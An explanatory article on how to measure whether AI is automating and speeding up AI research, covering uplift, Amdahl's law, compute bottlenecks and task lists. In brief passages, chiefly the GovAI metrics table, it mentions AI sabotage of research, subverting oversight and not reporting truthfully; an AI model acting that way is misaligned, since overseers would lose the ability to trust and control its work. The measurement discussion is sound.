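# Metrics for whether AI can automate scientific research, and what they miss

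## What it means for AI to automate or speed up research

Research automation is the use of AI to do research work that people did before, from one step of a project to the whole process. AI companies, governments and independent evaluators want to know how far it has gone and whether it has sped up research. They ask this most often about AI research, since better AI could speed up further AI research. But most of the figures they have are for things that are easier to measure, such as test scores or amounts of code.

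In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a much larger speedup on a single task than in its research overall. In one of its internal tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that Mythos Preview also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Yet in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic put AI's effect "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress (quoted in Kwa, 2026). By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with scores so close to the maximum that they no longer showed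 improvement. Even then, Anthropic did not believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026).

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a different picture. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data. They estimated that a combined index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That period includes April, so either AI's contribution grew a great deal after the spring or Anthropic had underestimated it. Task scores were little help in deciding which, because they were already close to their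 ceiling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) somewhat favors an earlier date, calling it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

People want to measure how much AI speeds up research because faster AI progress would leave less time for safety research and for governments and the public to respond. People would also understand and control less of the research as AI took over more of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names these as the two main concerns.

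### Automation, uplift and acceleration

Uplift is how much faster or more productive one person or team is with AI than without it. A company that reports an uplift of four could mean several things, which *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes. The company might mean that it would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration. Or it might mean that it would be indifferent between its AI and a staff four times as large. The larger staff would be worth much less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

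The figure could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This reading tends to overstate AI's benefit, because it counts time saved on work that nobody would have done by hand. Kwa, who works at METR, gives examples from the office, such as writing a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check. A fourth kind of figure, the share of work that AI does, is even harder to convert into a speedup. If AI does 90% of the work, the staff are not necessarily ten times as productive.

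Estimates of how much AI speeds up research can differ widely because they use different definitions. According to Kwa, the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at the company was about 1.55 times.

Research acceleration is the ratio of research progress per year with AI to progress per year from the same effort without it. It is normally smaller than uplift. Redwood Research estimates that if Anthropic's staff did work four times as fast, research on AI methods would go about 2.15 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. The models would improve only about 1.75 times as fast, since part of their improvement comes from larger training runs. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of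 AI progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding and estimates that a doubling would take an uplift of roughly ten, partly because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Both calculations use simple formulas with guessed constants, so the gap between them is unsurprising, but in both an uplift of two is far too small to double the pace.

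Each of the three quantities can change without the others. In a METR trial in early 2025, which Kwa recounts, open-source developers used AI on some of their tasks and not on the rest. AI automated part of their work but slowed them down by about 20% on average, though they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. A team can also prepare its experiments much faster and still learn no more in a year if those experiments have to wait for the same computers.

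Research can accelerate before it is fully automated. The Indian Express reported that at Anthropic in October 2026, people remained in control of the research process, and most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before AI could do the whole job. Toner and colleagues describe the reverse scenario, in which AI takes over more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to sustain the next, and AI capabilities level off early. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as a company buying more computing power. That is not research acceleration, and anyone who measures the pace of progress has to separate the two.

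### The stages of a research project

A single project makes it easier to see what AI could automate. Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that near-duplicate documents in its training data make its language models worse at arithmetic.

The team first has to choose this question over dozens of others that compete for the same people and computers. That takes research judgement, often called taste, which is skill at picking problems and experiments and interpreting the results. AI has some of this skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

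The team then designs the experiment, deciding how large the trial models should be, what to compare them with and how big a difference would count as an answer. Next, somebody has to write and debug the filter that removes the duplicates and assemble the two versions of the data. AI helped earliest and most at this stage. At the workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

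Running the experiment may only require starting the program. A large training run can take much more work, because researchers have to spread it over many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene while it runs. The team then analyses the results. AI can draw the charts and find patterns across runs, but somebody must still decide whether a two-point gain in arithmetic comes from the filter or from chance. Finally, the team writes up the finding, persuades colleagues to use the filter in the next big model, and uses what it learned to choose the next question.

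Researchers differ in how they divide the research process into stages. A small interview study that Toner and colleagues draw on has six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Chan and colleagues use four stages and count writing code as part of designing an experiment. Two companies where AI writes the code and people decide what to test could therefore report different degrees of automation for "experiment design", because one counts coding as part of it and the other doesn't.

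Another common division follows job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, set priorities and interpret surprises, while research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. Analysis is harder to place. Toner and colleagues class it with the engineers' work but assign the interpretation of unexpected results to the scientists. The division matters for measurement because most tests cover engineering work. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or setting a research direction. All these schemes also leave out other work a laboratory needs, such as raising money, hiring people and obtaining computers.

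### Proxies, sufficient metrics, and leading and lagging signs

A proxy is something people measure because what they want to know is hard to measure directly. Lines of code, for example, are a typical proxy for productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. A proxy can still be useful if its users know what a high value would establish.

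A metric is sufficient if nobody could reach its highest possible score unless research sped up substantially. The test of speeding up training code is not sufficient, because a model could do very well on it in a laboratory where experiments still take as long as before. The share of code that AI writes is not sufficient either, because it could reach 100% while people use the time they save to check that code. Even complete automation would not be sufficient if the levelling-off that Toner and colleagues describe happened.

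A sufficient metric, one on which a high value would show that AI had sped up research, would have to include the pace of discovery itself. If a laboratory kept its staff and computing power constant, brought in AI, and then made in one year the progress that used to take two, there would be little doubt that AI had sped up its research. No leading laboratory holds either constant, so someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI. Even on a sufficient metric, a low value does not rule out acceleration that the metric does not capture.

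Metrics also differ in timing. Benchmarks are leading indicators because they measure what AI could do and, as Toner and colleagues point out, a model has to be capable of a task before anyone can adopt it for that task. Company records of spending, staffing and delegated work are lagging indicators, but they reflect real use and show what has already changed. Some lag by a long time, since a company might sideline its researchers well before it changes whom it hires and fires.

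A government that waits for lagging signs may have little time left to act when it learns of a change, but one that relies on leading signs has to guess how capability will translate into practice. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

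### The GovAI framework

Chan and colleagues at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published the fullest list of metrics in March 2026, covering only research on AI. They separate the extent of automation, meaning how much of the work AI does, from its effects. One effect is on the pace of AI progress, including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research. The other is on what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human understanding and control the research needs and how much it gets. They sort their fourteen metrics into four groups by how the data would be collected.

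| Group | Metric | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on AI research tasks | Extent, progress |
| Experimental | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Extent, progress, oversight |
| Experimental | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight systems catch | Oversight |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight |
| Experimental | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Extent, progress |
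| Survey | Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Extent, progress, oversight |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Extent, oversight |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Oversight |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI subverted real research | Oversight |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent, progress, oversight |
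| Organisational | Division of computing power among activities | Extent |
| Organisational | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Extent |
| Organisational | Actions that AI may take, with or without human approval | Extent, oversight |

Ten of the fourteen metrics bear on the extent of automation and only five on progress. Just one of those five, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score, directly tracks the overall pace of progress. The others mostly allow comparisons, such as between the productivity gains of safety teams and those of teams that train new models. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, efficiency can improve because of better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, and the computing power metric does not distinguish among these causes. It therefore cannot show which of them AI contributed to.

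Chan and colleagues think no single metric suffices and recommend reading several together. If computing costs take up a growing share of research spending, AI may be replacing staff, or the company may simply be training bigger models. Records of how the company divides its computing power would help to tell which, since AI agents working inside the company use a different kind of computing from training runs. Those records could still mislead if the whole company were growing, so the researchers suggest comparing the computing AI uses for internal work with the computing used to serve customers. Headcount should fall as AI takes over, but people may become more valuable while some tasks still require them, so a company could keep hiring until quite late in the process.

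The data for these metrics can also be hard to collect. Companies can calculate computing's share of spending through ordinary accounting, but to count the defects in AI-generated work, they would have to label which work AI produced and agree on what a defect is. Companies would gather most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues consider some of the figures so sensitive that they would share them only with auditors or governments.

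They also see a limit that better data would not remove. AI might do nearly every task in a laboratory while progress was still limited by one task that only people could do, such as deciding the overall direction of research. Most of the metrics would then be high even though research was no faster. If AI later learned to do that task too, research could speed up dramatically, but the metrics would hardly change.

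## Why a high score need not mean faster research

Simple arithmetic shows how much one slow step can hold back a project. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it is sped up. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). AI therefore has to speed up more than half of the work to double a project's pace, and more than nine-tenths to make it ten times as fast.

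Suppose the project on near-duplicate documents takes 100 hours. The team spends 40 hours writing and debugging code, 25 waiting for experiments to run, and 35 on everything else, such as choosing the question, interpreting the result and persuading colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, those 40 hours become 4, and the project takes 64 hours, which is 1.56 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. If AI instead makes everything except the waiting ten times as fast, the other 75 hours become 7.5, and the project takes 32.5 hours, which is 3.1 times as fast. A test of coding speed would show the same tenfold gain in both cases.

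The share p has to be measured before the team starts using AI. After the coding speedup, the team spends only 4 of its 64 hours on code. Someone who surveyed the team then might conclude that faster coding could hardly matter, even though it had already cut the project's time by more than a third.

### When money can move to the slow steps

Amdahl's law gives the right answer if the resources for each step stay the same, but a real laboratory can often do better by reallocating them. If it needs fewer hours of programming, it can spend the money saved on more computers and shorten the wait. The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many tasks, whose outputs combine into progress through some kind of average.

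The effect of speeding up one research task on overall productivity depends on how the tasks are averaged. If two equally important tasks both start at a value of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, their ordinary average rises without limit. Their harmonic mean, the average behind Amdahl's law, rises only to 2 because the smaller value limits it. Jones thinks research is usually closer to the harmonic mean.

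In American and OECD statistics, labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending, and machines, buildings and materials make up the rest. Suppose everything in that remaining third became infinitely productive. If the budget for each task stayed fixed, research would go 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. If the laboratory also moved that third of its spending to the human tasks, they would have 1.5 times their former budget. The two effects multiply, but even then research would go only 2.25 times as fast. In the 100-hour project, if coding also took 40% of the budget, the same formula would give a speedup of about 1.9 when coding became ten times as fast, compared with 1.56 without moving any money.

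The ceiling is lower if AI can replace only some of the machines. It cannot replace a physics laboratory's particle accelerator, for example. Jones calculates that if AI did half of the machine tasks infinitely well, research would go only 1.44 times as fast. The ceiling rises steeply once AI takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, taking over a quarter of the human tasks would allow a fourfold acceleration, and taking over nine-tenths a 225-fold one. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would need to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it did the machine tasks. Improvement on the same benchmark tasks does not show whether AI is getting closer to taking over that many.

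The evidence that bottlenecks are this strong is indirect. Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and in the median field the inputs combined in a way close to the harmonic mean. But the study compared teams with different people, not different machines. Jones also gives a historical example. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The example is convincing for a tool that does one narrow task, but less so for AI that can do many. Jones expects that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

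### Labour and computing power

AI research is mostly thinking too, but the thinking has to be tested on computers. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. The version in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research effort, K is experiment compute (the computing power for running experiments), L is labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can substitute compute and labour for each other. When σ = 0, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry and gains nothing from extra drivers alone. When σ is infinite, the two are interchangeable. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of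 compute caps research effort, however much labour the laboratory adds.

The differences are very large. The table shows what happens if labour grows 900-fold while compute stays the same, starting from equal amounts and equal weights.

| σ | Relation between labour and compute | Research effort afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes (the harmonic mean) | 2 times |
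| 1 | The borderline case | 30 times |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 240 times |
| Infinite | Interchangeable | 450 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they asked how far the companies had shifted towards it. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. But the experiments worth running get more expensive as models grow. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could afford, σ came out at about zero, which would mean that extra labour can't make up for a shortage of compute.

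The data are too limited to distinguish between the two. There were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used outside the final training runs. The definitions may differ, but on that estimate research would have used far more compute than final training, rather than the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, a survey that asks managers how much more progress they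 would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers put a similar question to them, asking each to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labour. Computing for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate computers.

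Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Overall, they thought AI progress might go 2 to 20 times as fast, but they were very uncertain. The most cautious expected three years of normal progress to take two years, and thirty years of progress to take ten. The boldest expected sixty years of progress in three years. A third researcher thought the next three years of progress would come ten times as fast, but the next ten years only about three times as fast.

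These numbers are much smaller than 900. Under Amdahl's law, a twofold speedup would mean that about half of the work could not go faster, and a twentyfold speedup would mean that about 5% could not. Most of the estimates fall between the rows for 0.5 and 1 in the table, but the comparison is loose because the researchers were also allowing for other limits.

The five researchers interviewed disagreed most about whether extra thought could make up for scarce computing. AI workers could test more ideas on small models, where coding takes more time than computing. But some methods work only on large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4. Estimates of the speedup from better allocation of people and computers ranged from 5% to a hundredfold. The interviewers found the five through their own contacts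 and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Their answers are also guesses about a situation nobody has seen, made before AI agents did much research work. They are better evidence that researchers feel short of computing power than of how large any speedup would be.

### When ideas get harder to find

Research also uses up its easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the removal of duplicated text from training data as an example. It was an early and cheap improvement, and nobody can discover it again. A standard growth model expresses this as

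growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Suppose that AI doubles R once. Growth jumps at first, but as A rises, A^(−β) shrinks and the growth rate falls back. For lasting acceleration, AI's contribution has to keep growing. A laboratory could therefore measure a real acceleration soon after adopting a new model and find less of it two years later.

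Economists summarise this with the returns to research, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does the research and the returns are above one, progress speeds up with each round of improvement. Tadepalli compares estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models with his own of 1.07. Most of the ranges around these estimates include values both above and below one.

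Tadepalli finds that self-sustaining acceleration needs AI both to take on a growing share of research tasks and to get cheaper to run on each of them. Jones expects the share of tasks to matter most, but in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI took over tasks so quickly that acceleration was limited more by how fast costs fell.

Tadepalli's result depends heavily on how he estimates the share. He uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This treats all research tasks of the same length as equally hard for AI. METR cautions against that kind of reading. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the horizon is closer to what a new hire without background knowledge could do.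 Tadepalli also leaves shortages of experiment compute out of his model.

Progress can also stall when AI helps with only one part of model development. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, two necessary processes use computing power and AI makes only one of them more efficient. As that process uses less computing power, improving it further saves less and less. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They call the result a growth spurt. In their rough calibration, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-unit gain in capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. From reported uplift among engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it is rising.

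All these calculations depend on how the share of work that AI can do will change. If AI does its share instantly, raising that share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Some of the experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop expected AI to overcome each bottleneck soon after reaching it. Others expected some tasks to remain hard to automate for a long time, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that only they could do. Each group can explain away evidence against its view. Those who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools when models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, while those who expect slow progress can say that any newly automated tasks were the ones that were easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will settle the disagreement in advance.

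### The perfect-score test

One way to test whether a metric is sufficient is to imagine a world in which AI has a perfect score on it but research is barely faster. If that world is plausible, the metric is insufficient, and describing the world in detail usually shows what the metric leaves out.

PaperBench, a benchmark that Jones discusses, asks AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Each paper provides a question, a method and a result to aim for. A team doing new research has to decide what to study, design the test and work out what the result means, and PaperBench doesn't measure whether AI can do these things. An AI that could reproduce any published paper overnight would help the team check other people's work before building on it, but would save no more than the time the team used to spend on those checks.

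Coding tests don't measure the other inputs that research needs. In a laboratory short of computers, even an AI that wrote every program correctly and instantly would only lengthen the queue to run them. Other fields lack different inputs. In robotics, according to one of Forethought's interviewees, researchers cannot get enough real-world data. The amount of code a company produces is a poor measure of its research speed for the same reason, though it may be some guide to individual productivity. Thomas Kwa argues on METR's site that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies an uplift above two for individual researchers, but that doesn't establish how much faster the company's research goes.

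A count of experiments captures more, since a laboratory needs both code and computers to run more of them, but much of what it counts is not progress. A laboratory could run ten times as many experiments and learn very little, because they repeat one another or vary settings that do not matter. Some apparent discoveries are only noise. METR (2026) saw this when it let AI agents try to shorten the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final versions. Even for the best models, METR thought only about 70% of the contributions were good enough for the project's maintainer to accept.

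A metric that fails can still be useful. Anyone who knows how many hours each task in a project takes can use a coding speedup to estimate the speedup of the whole project, as in the 100-hour example, although the estimate will be too high if any task is left out. Jones suggests building benchmarks for this purpose. Their makers would measure AI and people on each task in a piece of research, then vary the inputs experimentally to find out how strongly the slow tasks limit the result. The usual score, the percentage of correct answers, is an ordinary average, which suits an exam much better than the design of a rocket, where one mistake can make the whole rocket fail.

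An evaluator could give an AI a fixed amount of computing power, let it run a whole research programme, from choosing questions to drawing conclusions, and compare its gains with those of a human team. Toner and colleagues mention this kind of benchmark as a possibility, but it would be expensive. A realistic version would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep private, and models may already have trained on the public equivalents. Checking the answers could also be expensive, since METR points out that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn whether a new training method works on a frontier model. Toner and colleagues add that AI may show little sign of progress on the most demanding research tasks until shortly before full automation, so the benchmark might give very little warning.

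The other option is to measure the outcome directly by tracking how quickly AI models improve. METR calls this "intrinsically a lagging metric" because a gain is visible only once a finished model has it. After that, detecting a faster pace may not take long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark scores into a single index, found in simulations that it could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the simulations used synthetic data, and a real index would have the faults of its benchmarks. Researchers would also still have to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress.

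### Low scores and fast research

AI can also speed up research despite a low score, as the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. Many people expect AI to take on longer and longer tasks by itself until it can do whole research projects, and they judge its effect on research by how close it is to that point. Paleka thinks that for now companies can gain more by combining people and AI, with each doing what they are good at.

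Suppose a project has ten equally long steps, all of them necessary, and AI can do nine. AI working alone never finishes a project, so it scores zero on any test that counts only completed projects. But if a person does the tenth step and AI does the other nine at ten times human speed, Amdahl's law implies that the project goes 5.3 times as fast as it would with people alone.

Paleka also gives a reason to expect AI's abilities to develop this unevenly. Nobody knows how to train research judgement well, because researchers often don't learn whether an idea was good until long afterwards. Many of the tasks that slow them down are much easier to train. AI can turn instructions into code, look for suspicious logic, fix minor faults that stop an experiment from starting, and warn researchers when a run goes wrong. Companies can produce many examples of such tasks with clear signs of success,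 or record how their own researchers do them. Paleka argues that a company that wanted faster research would probably train AI on these tasks first, and that tests of independent research would then be a poor guide to how fast the company's research was moving.

This kind of help could also shorten the waiting that the 100-hour example treated as fixed. If nobody notices a bug in the duplicate filter until the 25 hours of experiments are over, the team has to run them again. An AI that spots the bug in the first hour saves computing power as well as labour. Forethought's interviewees gave estimates for experiments without bugs that ranged from 5% faster to five times as fast. Better planning could also reduce the number of experiments. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a laboratory that chose better ones could speed up its research while running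 fewer.

Research benchmarks test agents working alone, but companies are likely to use AI in teams with people. Chan and colleagues list this among the benchmarks' limitations, and METR makes the same point about its own tests of agents. AI slowed down developers in METR's 2025 trial, even though in principle people with AI should do at least as well as people without it, because they can ignore it when it doesn't help. The later acceleration at Anthropic, where people still directed the research, fits Paleka's view better.

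Paleka's title overstates his case, though. An AI that writes bad code will not speed up coding, so a low score on one of the tasks he lists would be evidence against acceleration. He also gives no figures for how large the gains might be, and Amdahl's law limits them. If people still had to spend 35 hours of the 100-hour project choosing, interpreting and persuading, perfect help with everything else, including the waiting, would make the project at most 2.9 times as fast. A very low score on independent research is therefore reasonable evidence that research is not going a hundred times as fast, but poor evidence that its pace has not doubled.

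## Lists of the tasks and abilities that research needs

A test of independent research can show that AI fails without showing which parts of the work it can already do. To find that out, an evaluator needs a list of what research involves. Some lists name tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and others name abilities, such as planning. Forecasters use both kinds to judge how much of the work a benchmark covers and how far AI is from doing the rest. But nobody can check that such a list is complete, and if AI can't do something the list omits, that can hold up the rest of the research.

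### Interviews with eight researchers in 2024

For Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. Their accounts fell into the six areas of work that Toner and colleagues later drew on, from creating hypotheses to studying other people's work.

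Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of the choice of question and early planning, but this work seemed to take little time. Writing and debugging code took far more. One researcher estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. A list weighted by hours would therefore look very different from one weighted by importance. The areas also overlap. When a bug interrupts an experiment, the researcher has to guess at causes and run small experiments to test them before continuing.

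Asked what stood in the way of automation, the interviewees named five abilities that AI lacked.

| Missing ability | Example from the interviews | Raised by | Of these, expected large improvement within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An agent reports that a new method failed, and nobody knows whether the method or the agent's code was at fault | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | Raising a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means work | 4 | 2 |
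| Long-context reasoning | Making real use of a whole code repository, as opposed to merely loading it | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | Finding an abstraction that suits both the learning method and the hardware | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | Inventing training methods that work only at very large scale | 2 | 0 |

They disagreed about how far automation would go in the next five years. Two expected agents that could write code and run experiments from a plain description, which might do half or more of their current work. Two others expected little automation, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four thought AI assistants would keep getting more useful without fully automating many tasks. But all eight expected automation to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

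The sample was small, with eight people recruited through publications, contacts and referrals, and Owen treats their estimates as speculative. Their agreement is still notable because some of them differed widely on how much AI would speed up their work.

### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That task covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so it is little use for tracking which parts AI has taken over.

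Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list for leading AI companies. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and sorted the tasks into six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) applies the list to the company's own records and labels the categories decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

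The "run" category, for example, has three branches: keeping large computing clusters healthy, keeping models available to the public, and monitoring runs. Monitoring means watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course. Each branch divides into individual tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They made finer divisions where the work needs research judgement, because people disagree most about how soon AI will have that judgement.

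They rated each task for how much of it they thought current AI automates.

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: an occasional lookup, some brainstorming or polishing of text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts, while a person drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves |
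| 5 | Autonomous: works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt, and they ask readers to report tasks that are missing or wrongly described. They add that even a complete list would need measurements of how well AI does each task. They don't know which tasks AI would have to take over before AI research began to accelerate itself sharply. The scale is also limited as a measure of speed because it doesn't weight tasks by the hours people spend on them. If AI reached 5 on fifty of sixty tasks, the other ten could still take up most of a researcher's week.

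The list is more useful for interpreting other evidence. An evaluator can check which of the sixty-odd tasks a benchmark covers, or ask researchers how much AI helps with each. Denain, Kwon and Ho warn that without a list, forecasters tend to extend whatever trend is easiest to measure.

### Why lists tend to be too short

Skilled people do many things they cannot put into words. A researcher may see that a training curve looks wrong long before being able to say why. LessWrong user Randaly makes this point in *Comments on AI 2027*, using James C. Scott's term "legible". Scott calls a practice legible when outsiders can understand it through standard categories and measurements. Companies train AI on text and test it on tasks with measurable answers, so work that is hard to write down is likely to be missing from both the training data and the tests.

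One researcher in Owen's interviews spent much of the time dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which a typical paper would never mention. Another had to reverse-engineer the design of AI chips to write faster code for them. Two of the eight researchers stressed organising training across many machines, but nobody proposed a concrete test of it. Those who ran only small experiments barely mentioned this work, so a list drawn from their accounts alone would have left it out.

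People also leave out abilities that every competent colleague has. A job description for an engineer seldom mentions trying to do what was asked and reporting truthfully whether it worked, but an AI can't be assumed to do either. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one forecaster suggests that "epistemics and alignment", roughly how soundly an AI reasons and whether it pursues the intended goal, could become the bottleneck for AI coding. Members of the same group had published a list of what AI coders still lacked a year earlier, and it did not include epistemics and alignment.

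Lists also have no obvious place for the work that joins tasks together. One of Owen's interviewees suggested dividing a typical programming project into about fifteen steps and testing AI on each, but pointed out that an AI might manage the steps separately without managing them in sequence. The difficulty grows when several agents share a project, because somebody has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results. A list of programming skills doesn't include these tasks.

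Other tasks arise only after AI has taken over existing ones. Supervising agents was not among the six areas of work in 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's researchers were complaining of low-quality AI output that they had to review closely before using it at larger scale. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

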